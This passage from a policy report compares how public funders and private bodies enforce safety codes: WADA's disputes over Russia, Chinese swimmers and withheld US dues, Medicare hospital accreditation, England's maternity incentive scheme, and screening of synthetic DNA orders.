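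Exclusion therefore had more force than money, but it did not end the deception in Russia, where someone altered the laboratory data after years of suspensions. RUSADA still runs a testing programme, and it collected 11,119 samples in 2025 and reported 109 suspected violations, according to TASS's *Russian Anti-Doping Agency inspectors collect over 11,100 doping samples in 2025* (2026). Because the figures come from RUSADA itself, they cannot show how much doping it misses.

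One weakness Sochi exposed was that the host country ran the testing. Twelve years later, in June 2026, a WADA working group recommended that a host's agency no longer plan the tests, choose which athletes to test or manage the results at major events, as Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) reports. WADA's board approved restrictions on host agencies in November.

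The Russian case also strained WADA's finances. Vaughan and Ordway write in *The US has exposed the World Anti-Doping Agency's precarious funding model* that Russia was one of WADA's biggest government funders while WADA was investigating it, and that WADA had to look for private money for the first time. They call equal funding by governments and the Olympic movement "a fox guarding the henhouse" because the funders include the countries with the most cases to investigate.

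### The Chinese swimmers and the American dues

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had eaten contaminated food and suspended nobody. WADA accepted the explanation and did not appeal, so the swimmers could compete at the Tokyo Olympics. The New York Times made the case public in April 2024.

WADA commissioned an inquiry from Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, who cleared its conduct. Rahul Gupta, who directed the White House drug policy office and sat on WADA's Executive Committee at the time of the inquiry, criticized it before a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Dr. Rahul Gupta*, Gupta (2025) said that the Executive Committee had never heard about the positive tests, that WADA's management had in effect imposed Cottier on it, and that the inquiry's scope was too narrow. He also said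 that Cottier had found serious faults in how the Chinese agency handled the case but did not follow them up.

Gupta's office, which pays the American dues to WADA, set six conditions for payment. Among other things, WADA had to commission an independent audit of how it applies the Code, consult the Executive Committee before major decisions, and drop litigation affecting the US Anti-Doping Agency. It also had to shelve plans for new sanctions on governments that do not pay, and let the United States keep its seat on the committee. The audit would have benefited athletes in every country, but the last two conditions mainly protected the United States.

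WADA refused, and the United States withheld its 2024 contribution of $3.6 million. This was the largest contribution from any country and about 6 percent of WADA's budget, according to figures in Steptoe's *US Tensions With WADA Continue Against An Olympic Backdrop* (2026). Vaughan and Ordway put it at 13.6 percent of the half of the budget that governments fund. They add that the IOC does not match dues that governments fail to pay, so WADA can lose two dollars for every dollar withheld.

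The Trump administration withheld the 2025 dues as well. In February 2026 it signed a spending law that sets aside $3.7 million for WADA, the body that oversees compliance with the Code. The law releases the money only after an audit by "external anti-doping experts and experienced independent auditors", according to AP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026).

WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that the US contribution "is not conditional" and that existing audits were enough. In a longer statement, reported in Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, WADA said that if every government attached conditions to its dues, "it would lead to chaos". It cited yearly financial audits by the accounting firm PwC, an internal auditor engaged in 2025 and an accredited compliance programme. The financial audits do not address the American complaint, which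 is about how WADA handles doping cases. But WADA has a fair point about chaos, because a regulator that takes instructions from its largest funder will soon have trouble investigating that funder.

By late November 2026 the United States owed the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) $11,425,221 in contributions covering three years, according to *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile A Minute, 2026). Russia had not paid either, and says that sanctions and banking restrictions stopped its transfers. WADA had left posts vacant, postponed or dropped projects and cut research funding. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the agency's risk committee now ranks finances as its biggest risk.

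Even so, the money has not forced WADA to accept the audit. Other governments contributed more, and the board approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, 8.5 percent above the forecast for 2026. The United States has lost its seat on the Executive Committee and much of its formal influence over the reforms it wants. The two sides exchanged letters in the weeks before the November board meeting.

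The sports side has also threatened exclusion in this dispute. WADA considered a rule barring officials from major events if their countries withhold dues, but put off the decision in March. According to Gupta, the IOC wrote a clause into the contract for the 2034 Winter Games in Salt Lake City that lets it withdraw the Games if American authorities do not respect WADA's "supreme authority". Neither threat has led to payment. Vaughan and Ordway would rather change where the money comes from, for example through an independent trust fund that takes a small share of sport's income from broadcasting, sponsorship and tickets.

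### Sport that does not need the money

The largest North American leagues, including the National Football League, the National Basketball Association and Major League Baseball, have not signed the Code. They test players under agreements with the players' unions, as Davoren and colleagues explain. Their penalties are milder. Baseball suspends a player for 80 games, about half a season, for a first positive steroid test, while a serious first offence under the Code can bring a four-year ban.

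Governments can still influence the leagues, though. In early 2005 baseball's penalty for a first offence was a ten-day suspension. Congress then summoned star players and officials to televised hearings and discussed legislation, and by November the league and the union had agreed on 50 games. No grant was at stake; the pressure came from publicity and the prospect of a law, much as public pressure seems to have moved the Australian Football League. Baseball still kept its own rules and tests. It is unclear whether its players dope more than Olympic athletes, because Davoren and colleagues surveyed only athletes under the Code.

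The Enhanced Games is a private event that permits some performance-enhancing drugs. According to Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility*, its organisers set the first edition for 24 May 2026 and offered $250,000 per event won, with possible bonuses of $1 million. The essay links the Games to the investors Peter Thiel and Christian Angermayer and to Donald Trump Jr. WADA condemned the Games as dangerous and irresponsible. The Games' founder, Aron D'Souza, promised medical screening and called it the "safest sporting event in history".

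The promoters use the surveys to support their case. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* notes that their material suggests a large share of athletes already dope in secret. The academic critics Kayser, Mauron and Miah had argued in 2007 that supervised doping could be ethically preferable to hidden use. The weakness of this argument is that allowing doping openly would press clean athletes to take drugs to keep up, and even by the higher estimates, about half of athletes are clean.

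Sports bodies have responded by threatening the people who take part. In 2025 World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, adopted a rule that can exclude anyone who competes in, coaches at or supports such an event. The rule is a serious threat to a young swimmer with Olympic hopes, but not to one at the end of a career who could win $250,000. The Stanford essay proposes making promoters legally liable for the harm and requiring health funds and medical oversight. These duties would need a law, because the promoters have signed no code and receive no grant that could be withdrawn.

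## Hospital safety standards and Medicare payment

Few American hospitals could do without public money. Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, together pay for more than two-fifths of the country's hospital care. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet the conditions of participation, which are federal health and safety requirements on matters such as nursing, infection control, medical records and the building. A hospital that loses its Medicare agreement can lose its Medicaid income as well.

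The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs both programmes, writes the conditions but leaves most inspections to others. A state agency can inspect a hospital on CMS's behalf, or the hospital can pay a private accrediting organisation to do it. CMS accepts the organisation's approval as proof that the hospital meets the conditions, which gives the hospital "deemed status". Most hospitals choose accreditation, usually by the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951. Nine approved accreditors inspect more than 9,000 hospitals, clinics and other care providers a year (CMS, 2026).

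To get CMS's approval, an accreditor must show that its standards are at least as strict as the federal conditions. CMS invites public comment on the application, has 210 days to decide and can approve a programme for up to six years. The accreditor must inspect each hospital without warning at least once every 36 months. It may add requirements of its own, so an accredited hospital follows a code that is partly federal and partly private.

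### The Joint Commission's special position, 1965 to 2008

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, thousands of hospitals had to qualify within about a year. The Joint Commission already had standards and inspectors, so Congress named it in the statute. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission or the American Osteopathic Association automatically met all but three of the health and safety requirements, according to the National Academies' *Medicare* (1990). The exceptions were utilisation review, which checks whether patients need the care they receive, and special rules for psychiatric and long-term care.

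The original law also barred the government from setting most of its own requirements higher than the Joint Commission's. Congress removed that limit in 1972 and allowed the government to re-inspect accredited hospitals, but the Commission could still amend its standards without federal consent and keep its status. MDedge's *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight* explains that this status was automatic and outside CMS's control.

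Critics complained that the Commission almost never refused accreditation and rarely revoked it, even after serious malpractice. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo*, some states may have stopped relying on it for hospital licences as a result. In July 2008 Congress overrode President Bush's veto of a wider Medicare law that ended the Commission's special position and required it to apply to CMS like any other accreditor. The Commission accredited 88 percent of the nation's hospitals at the time, according to AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*. Credentialing Resource Center's *Medical Staff Alert* reports that Congress allowed two years for the change so that no hospital's accreditation would lapse.

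CMS has kept approving the Joint Commission, most recently for July 2025 to July 2030 (*Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission*, 2025). Refusing would be difficult because state agencies would suddenly have to inspect thousands more hospitals. But since 2008, CMS has been able to demand changes before it renews its approval.

### The Life Safety Code and its dated editions

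The federal conditions also include a privately written fire safety code, the Life Safety Code, published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a non-profit standards body. The code covers exits, alarms, sprinklers, fire doors and the barriers that keep smoke out of wards. NFPA committees revise it about every three years, and no single interest may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee.

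Medicare requires hospitals to follow a specific edition of the safety code. Federal agencies can give an outside document legal force by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference, but under federal rules the citation covers only the edition the agency approved. To adopt a newer edition, CMS has to propose a rule, take comments and issue a final version. Otherwise, a private committee could change hospitals' legal duties without a government decision.

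Medicare's safety requirements can fall years behind the NFPA's current code. CMS adopted the 2000 edition of the Life Safety Code in 2003 and kept it until July 2016, by which time the NFPA had published five newer editions. CMS then moved to the 2012 edition, which was still in force for Medicare when the NFPA published its 2024 edition. By contrast, WADA's annual changes to its list of banned substances bind states unless they object.

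Until CMS adopts a newer edition, a hospital may have to satisfy both a state building code based on a recent edition and a Medicare inspector using an older one. CMS has eased the problem with waivers. In 2013, for example, it let hospitals use parts of the 2012 edition three years before adopting it. It can also waive a provision that would cause a hospital unreasonable hardship, as long as patients stay safe.

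Some delay is useful, because rebuilding is expensive and few hospitals could keep up with a new edition every three years. The 2016 rule gave hospitals in existing buildings taller than 75 feet another 12 years to install sprinklers throughout. But a 16-year gap between a text and its replacement is probably due more to slow federal rulemaking than to a judgement about what hospitals could afford.

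### Faults that accreditors missed

For years CMS checked the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. Inspectors classify a fault as "condition-level" if it substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. If the state team found any such fault that the accreditor had not cited, CMS counted the accreditor's whole inspection as a miss. It divided the misses by the number of re-inspections to get what it calls the disparity rate.

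CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a new federal rule, gives these rates for the 2019 fiscal year:

| Type of provider | Re-inspections that found a missed serious fault | Change from 2018, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 42% | −5 |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 45% | +7 |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 46% | +5 |
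| Outpatient surgery centres | 34% | −7 |
| Hospices | 19% | +3 |
| Home health agencies | 8% | −11 |

A rate of 42 percent means that in about two out of five hospitals, the accreditor left at least one serious fault unreported, not that accreditors overlooked 42 percent of serious faults. An accreditor that found nine out of ten faults would have the same rate as one that found none. Conditions can also change in 60 days, and state inspectors make mistakes. Many of the missed faults have been in the building, such as gaps in fire barriers, rather than in patient care, but CMS still regards them as grounds for ending payment.

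The only newer figures cover October 2019 to early March 2020 and rest on smaller samples, with just five re-inspections of psychiatric hospitals. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) explains that CMS then suspended the re-inspections because of the pandemic. CMS had still not resumed them when it issued the 2026 rule. It now uses a different check, first tried in 2018, in which state inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and score its work. CMS carried out 30 of these observations in fiscal year 2019, paused them in August 2019 and resumed them in fiscal year 2024. Its next report to Congress will cover 2022 to 2024.

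Observing the accreditor's inspection spares hospitals a second one and avoids the problem of changes between visits. However, inspectors who know someone is scoring them will probably be more thorough than usual. The old method measured ordinary inspections, because the state team arrived after the accreditor had finished.

### Whether patients do better in accredited hospitals

The largest comparison of the two routes appeared in the BMJ in 2018. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues studied 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over at 4,400 American hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited and 1,063 relied on state inspection. The patients were admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery. The researchers adjusted the results for how ill the patients were.

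Among medical patients, 10.2 percent died within 30 days in accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent in state-inspected ones, a difference that did not meet the study's strict preset threshold for statistical significance. Readmissions within 30 days were lower in accredited hospitals, at 22.4 percent against 23.2 percent, and this difference did meet the threshold. Among surgical patients, mortality was 2.4 percent in both groups, and readmissions did not differ significantly. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors.

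Hospitals choose between private accreditation and state inspection, and those inspected by the state tend to be smaller and more rural, so even these small differences may come from something other than accreditation. The study also has little bearing on whether the federal conditions save lives, because both groups have to meet them. It suggests that paying a private inspector instead of relying on state inspection brings patients little or no extra benefit.

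Other research is more favourable to accreditation. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, compared how often hospitals gave patients recommended treatments. Accredited hospitals gave them more often in 2004, and the gap had widened by 2008. Four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission, and the measures did not cover whether patients recovered. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one. Some of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards with those that complied poorly, so they are better evidence for following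 the standards than for being accredited.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV on 24 measures. Only heart failure mortality differed significantly, and it was lower at Joint Commission hospitals. With 24 comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, about one would look significant by chance.

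Inspections may lower patient mortality while they are under way. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during the Joint Commission's surprise visits with those admitted to the same hospitals in the weeks before and after. Mortality within 30 days was 7.03 percent for inspection weeks and 7.21 percent for the other weeks, and the gap was wider in major teaching hospitals. The improvement disappeared once the inspectors had left. Staff were presumably more careful while someone was watching. The study is good evidence that inspection can change behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that a visit every three years changes it for long.

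### Why Medicare rarely ends payment

A hospital with a condition-level fault normally has 90 days to correct it before Medicare ends its agreement. If inspectors find "immediate jeopardy", a fault that has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death, the limit is 23 days. The hospital submits a plan to correct the fault, the inspectors return, and in nearly all cases Medicare continues to pay.

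In 2007 CMS ended payments to Martin Luther King Jr.-Harbor Hospital, a public hospital in a poor district of Los Angeles, after patients had died and the hospital had repeatedly failed inspections. The hospital lost about $200 million a year and soon closed its emergency department and wards. A replacement did not open until 2015. In 2011 CMS found that patients were in immediate jeopardy at Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas, which stood to lose more than $400 million a year. CMS signed an agreement that continued the payments while Parkland corrected its problems under the supervision of outside monitors, and the hospital passed its inspection in 2013.

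The Los Angeles case supports the claim that funders hold back from enforcement for fear of hurting the people a programme serves. It also shows how few options CMS has with hospitals. Since 1987 CMS has been able to fine nursing homes or stop paying for their new patients, but when a hospital breaches the conditions, it can do little except set a deadline for compliance and then end all the hospital's Medicare payments.

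The formula for when compliance pays implies that hospitals should hardly ever risk breaking the rules. If compliance costs $2 million and $400 million is at stake, a hospital that cares only about money should comply as soon as it sees a one in 200 chance of being caught and cut off. Yet inspectors kept finding serious faults. Some managers probably did not know about theirs. The deadline is another reason, because a hospital that is caught can keep its funding by fixing the fault in time. It then pays only what it would have had to spend anyway, and it may have put off that spending for up to three years. The threat of termination is strong enough to get faults repaired once inspectors find them, but it gives hospitals much less reason to look for them beforehand.

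### Inspectors who sell advice

Hospitals pay the accreditors that inspect them and can switch to another. An accreditor known to be strict may lose customers, and withdrawing a hospital's accreditation certainly loses that customer. By contrast, WADA pays for its audits of sports bodies and chooses whom to audit. Managers of accredited hospitals also often sit on the accreditors' boards. CMS recently found two inspectors who worked for organisations that their accreditors were inspecting.

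Four of the nine accreditors also sell consulting services, including mock inspections, reviews of a hospital's procedures and help with correcting faults. After a Wall Street Journal investigation in 2017, CMS asked for comments on the practice and received 128. About half of the commenters, mainly accreditors and their customers, saw no conflict of interest. The rest, including individuals, medical advocacy groups and one accreditor, did see one. NCHR, a research group that takes no money from companies whose products it studies, also objected and pointed to serious faults that state inspectors had found after accreditors missed them.

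An accreditor that sells advice to a hospital might overlook faults there to show that the advice worked, or exaggerate them to sell more. CMS has not shown that either happens often. It acknowledged in the 2026 rule that it had seen no evidence that larger hospitals that buy advice consistently do better at inspection than smaller ones that do not.

Accreditors mainly reply that they keep their inspection and consulting businesses apart. Under their "firewall" policies, inspectors do not learn what the consultants found or which hospitals hired them. One accreditor noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had examined its firewall without finding a problem. Accreditors also argue that nobody knows their standards better, that advice makes hospitals safer, and that it is most useful just before an inspection. CMS answered that hospitals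 can hire an independent consultant, and that despite a firewall the conflict might affect the final accreditation decision even if the inspection was fair. This concern is reasonable because the managers who decide whether to keep a customer are responsible for both businesses.

CMS (2024) proposed limits on the consulting that accreditors sell to hospitals. In June 2026 it published the final rule, which takes effect on 16 June 2027. An accreditor may not sell consulting to a hospital before its first inspection, in the 12 months before each later inspection, or in response to a complaint the accreditor received about the hospital. In a normal three-year cycle, that leaves 24 months when it may sell consulting. General teaching about the standards is still allowed. An accreditor that breaks the limits risks a review of its programme or the loss of its approval.

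The rule also bars accreditors' staff from taking part in inspections of organisations in which they or their close relatives have an interest. An accreditor that scores badly when CMS observes its work must publish a plan for improvement. CMS also defined "unannounced" in the regulations, because some accreditors had been warning hospitals of visits. It worries that a hospital with notice will paint walls, clear blocked corridors and cancel staff leave.

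CMS gave way on some points, including its plan to collect every inspector's declaration of interests each year. It will instead see the declarations on request and when an accreditor applies for approval. CMS also agreed with the objection that, to respect the 12-month limit, the consulting arm needs to know roughly when each customer's next inspection is due, so the accreditation arm has to pass that information across the firewall. The rule leaves the largest source of the conflict in place, because hospitals will still choose and pay their inspectors.

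### England's Maternity Incentive Scheme

English hospitals can earn back part of what they pay for negligence cover by declaring that their maternity units are safe. National Health Service (NHS) trusts, public organisations that each run one or more hospitals, pay a yearly contribution to NHS Resolution, the public body that covers them against negligence claims. In 2018 NHS Resolution began adding 10 percent to the maternity part of the contribution. Trusts that showed they had completed ten safety actions got the extra money back, plus a share of the money other trusts had failed to earn back. Those that fell short could receive a smaller sum to help them improve.

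The actions include reviewing deaths, planning staffing and reporting incidents to national investigators. Professional bodies developed the actions in their own fields, according to HFMA's *Maternity safety*. The royal colleges for obstetricians and for midwives, for example, worked on the training and staffing actions. The text is therefore a joint product, much like the conditions that an accredited American hospital meets, but the check is much lighter because trusts certify themselves. The chief executive and the board sign the declaration and discuss it with the local body that buys the trust's services. NHS Resolution compares some answers with national databases, including records of newborn care, and can report a false declaration to other regulators as a possible failure of governance.

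Some declarations proved badly wrong. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust reassessed its returns for the first two years and found too little evidence that it met every standard, according to its *Maternity Incentive Scheme Statement* (2020). It agreed to repay the money it had received in 2018. An independent review of the same trust concluded in 2022 that 201 babies might have survived with better care over two decades. Patient Safety Learning's *hospitals forced to repay millions* puts the early repayments by seven trusts at £8.5 million. Leeds had wrongly claimed £5 million, according to the BBC's *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care*, and 24 trusts had to repay money from the scheme's first four years, 18 of them more than once. About 120 trusts in England provide maternity care, so roughly one in five was found to have made a false declaration.

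Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a trust has £1 million to recover and would get £200,000 if it admitted to missing one action. If it claims to have completed all ten and has a 30 percent chance of being discovered, it keeps £700,000 on average. A fine on top of repayment would have to exceed about £1.7 million before honesty paid better, and the fine would come out of a hospital's budget for patients. Few boards can have made this calculation, and many probably misjudged whether their evidence was good enough. But the scheme gave them a reason not to check it closely, because missing one action out of ten lost them most of the money. Leeds later received £2.1 million from a separate NHS Resolution fund for improving maternity care, which made sense for its patients but further reduced the penalty's effect.

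Fiona Winser-Ramm, whose daughter died after birth in Leeds, asked how anyone could trust the other areas in which hospitals assess themselves. The Pentagon has had the same problem and is replacing many of its contractors' self-declarations on cybersecurity with outside certification. Random visits to a few maternity units each year would cost less than certification and would at least give an estimate of how many declarations are false.

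In March 2026 NHS Resolution published an evaluation of the scheme's first six years, carried out by its own staff with help from a research institute at the University of Cambridge. NHS Resolution's *Maternity (Perinatal) Incentive Scheme Year 8* reports that the scheme had made trust boards pay more attention to maternity care and that the financial incentive was crucial. These findings rest largely on the views of people involved in the scheme. It is harder to establish whether the scheme has made mothers and babies safer, and the law firm Weightmans notes that the evaluation could not easily trace outcomes to particular actions. In its eighth year, the scheme has six revised safety actions instead of the original ten. Trust boards still make the declarations themselves, and the next are due by 2 March 2027.

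## Laboratory safety rules and the screening of DNA orders

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to handle research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The year before, leading biologists had called for a pause in some of these experiments because nobody knew whether bacteria carrying such DNA could harm people outside the laboratory. The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, issued Guidelines based on that principle.

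An NIH advisory committee made up mostly of scientists worked out the details of the Guidelines, so the people who had to follow the rules had a large part in writing them. But NIH can amend the Guidelines without researchers' consent, whereas sports bodies hold a veto over the World Anti-Doping Code.

### One grant binds the whole institution

NIH enforces the Guidelines, which are not a statute, through the terms of its grants. An institution that receives even a modest NIH grant for recombinant DNA research has to follow them in all such research, including projects that a company or a charity pays for.

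Each institution must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, including at least two from outside the institution. The committee reviews proposed experiments, decides what containment they need, and reports serious accidents and violations to NIH. Researchers must get its approval before they start riskier work, but for many low-risk experiments they only have to notify it. Colleagues appointed by the institution therefore do most of the checking. They understand the work and are on site, but they are not independent.

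NIH can suspend or end funding for a project that breaks the rules, and for all other recombinant DNA research at the same institution. As a milder penalty, it can insist on approving the institution's projects in advance. It has seldom withdrawn funding. In the best-known case, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the necessary approval. Cline lost some federal grants and resigned as head of a division, but NIH did not cut off funding for the university's other research.

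NIH used the penalty so rarely that it is hard to tell how much the threat of it mattered. Researchers had other reasons to comply. They had helped to write the rules, and many feared that an accident would lead Congress to write stricter ones.

Private firms without NIH grants had no duty to follow the Guidelines, but many did. In 1977 Congress was considering bills that would have extended the rules to industry, and voluntary compliance weakened the case for them. That year Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on everyone who did recombinant DNA work there, and other towns copied it. Firms also hired from universities, where the Guidelines were normal practice, and ignoring an accepted standard would have looked bad in court after an accident. But NIH had no authority over these firms and saw only what they chose to show it, so their record is harder to judge than that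 of the universities.

### Sellers write a screening protocol

By the early 2000s laboratories could order DNA sequences from companies instead of cutting and joining all their DNA themselves. In 2002 scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which raised the question of who was ordering which sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the companies tried to answer that question before any government told them to.

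To screen a DNA order, the seller compares the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and a human expert looks at any match. The seller also checks who the customer is and, if the sequence is worrying, why the customer wants it.

Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, but it relied on volunteers and faded away. In 2008 a group of German firms drafted a code that relied on expert review. The following year two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said that many firms already did better, and by September the two had withdrawn their plan. In November they joined three other companies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose common protocol included expert review.

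The protocol requires members to screen every order and keep records for eight years. Since 2017 it has also limited the sale of sequences from regulated pathogens to genuine laboratories in government, universities, non-profit institutes and industry.

Eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, the US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance on the same subject. The final version, issued in 2010, was voluntary and took existing industry practice into account, though some firms thought it weaker than their own practice. Since then, each side has revised its text partly in response to the other's. The department widened its guidance in 2023, and in September 2024 the IGSC issued a third version of its protocol to align it more closely with the new federal rules. The two texts overlap but are not strictly a joint safety code, and neither side can veto changes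 to the other's text.

The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's capacity for making genes to order. This is the industry's own figure, and it leaves out much of the trade in shorter pieces of DNA. Because it measures capacity, there could still be many small sellers that do not screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set a goal that over 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers by 2030. This suggests that they think the present share is lower.

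Small sellers have a financial reason not to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told KPBS in 2019 that the cost of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed much the same, because a highly paid employee has to review each near match. A company that screens pays for that time and sometimes turns away an order, which a competitor that doesn't screen may then fill. Jason Gammack, an industry executive, calls the IGSC system "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

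### Binding the buyer to move the seller

In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA from sellers that screen orders. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because guidance was easier to update and needed no regulator. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most sellers were complying voluntarily, but it repeated the idea of a condition on buyers because federal grantees and contractors made up so much of the market. California took a step in that direction in 2022 by requiring its state university system to write purchasing guidance that favours sellers with safeguards.

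The federal condition came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which covered synthetic DNA out of concern that AI could help people misuse it. OSTP, the White House's science policy office, published the resulting rules in April 2024 as the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and revised them that September. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to screen orders, verify customers who wanted worrying sequences, report suspicious orders, keep records for three years and protect their data.

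A DNA supplier can ignore the screening framework, but its federally funded customers then have to buy from another supplier. The supplier receives no grant and signs no agreement with the government. It also has no contract with a flow-down term, which passes government requirements on to subcontractors and now appears in some federal AI contracts.

A DNA seller that doesn't screen its orders stands to lose the profit it makes on federally funded customers. Suppose a company sells $15 million of DNA a year to federally funded laboratories at a 20 percent profit. Losing those customers would cost it $3 million a year, so it is worth spending $1 million on screening. A company with a tenth of those sales would lose only $300,000. If its screening costs $400,000, because much of the cost does not shrink with sales, it would do better not to screen and to sell only to other customers. A company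 with no federally funded customers loses no profit by not screening.

The strength of the incentive depends on the share of sales that comes from funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers, though no official figure exists. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put American buyers at 30 to 40 percent of world purchases. Multiplying the two gives federally funded buyers roughly 23 to 30 percent of the world market. The true figure may be lower, because drug companies buy a lot of DNA and a count of customers doesn't show how much each one spends.

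That still matters to foreign sellers that want American university customers. Mehta and Hopkins expect access to the American market to spread screening abroad without a treaty. Large Chinese companies such as BGI had already joined the IGSC, although China has no national rule on screening.

Some buyers extended the condition beyond what the government asked. Texas A&M University (2025) applied it to all its life-science research regardless of who paid, including research it supported abroad, and required biosafety committee approval before a purchase. The NIH Guidelines have also applied regardless of who pays for the research since the 1970s, and one purchasing rule is presumably easier to run than two.

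### Declarations that nobody checked

Under the 2024 framework, a supplier only had to declare, on its website or on request, that it complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* opens by noting that recipients of federal research money must buy from suppliers that follow the framework, and then declares that the company does. The condition on buyers had clearly influenced at least this seller. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept a public list of such declarations so that researchers could see which suppliers they were allowed to buy from.

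A company may declare that it screens DNA orders because it wants the customers, so the declaration does not show that its screening works. Biden's order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to develop technical specifications and ways to check that they were met, and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests. Neither agency had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

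The existing outside tests are not reassuring, though the industry disputes the main one. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had supplied material that the researchers thought screening should stop. Twelve of the 36 were IGSC members, so signing the protocol did not guarantee that a company would stop such orders. The IGSC replied that the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had screened them correctly. That is a fair defence of the customer checks, but it is less reassuring about the sequence checks, because the test did not establish how the companies would have handled the same orders from a stranger.

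In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies reported that AI-designed sequences could get past some screening software. After the team helped produce an update, the software missed about 3 percent of them. A written standard for screening software therefore goes out of date quickly, and a supplier's declaration from 2024 is weak evidence of how well it screens today.

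### A condition suspended after nine days

The purchasing rule took effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. The order also called for a plan within 180 days to extend screening to research without federal money. The administration missed both deadlines, in August and November 2025.

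The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for all institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers with robust screening and customer checks, with enforcement instead of voluntary declarations. The new administration supported the old one's funding condition and wanted a stricter version, but for a year and a half researchers did not know which rule applied.

Epstein and colleagues treat the 2024 framework as rescinded. If so, the voluntary 2023 guidance would seem to remain in effect, but some researchers told them they thought the framework had already replaced it. ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. As late as October 2026, Ram warned companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* about the framework's second stage, due on 13 October, and noted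 that the promised guidance for it had not appeared.

*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for Congress to write the funding condition into law, which would prevent a new president from withdrawing it by executive order. How long the condition lasts affects whether sellers invest in screening. If a screening system costs $6 million to set up and protects $3 million of profit a year, it pays for itself only if the condition lasts at least two years. A company that has seen a condition lapse after nine days will be slower to spend the money next time, even if the next version has heavier penalties.

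The private protocol stayed in effect during the suspension because IGSC members had adopted it voluntarily and no president could withdraw it. California's 2022 law and a 2024 international technical standard that includes screening also stayed in place. The companies that cared most about screening therefore probably changed little. The suspension mattered more for sellers that would screen only to keep federally funded customers, which were the sellers the condition was meant to influence.

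### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 15 months late. The policy phases in over 340 days and is fully in force in October 2027, two and a half years after the first condition took effect.

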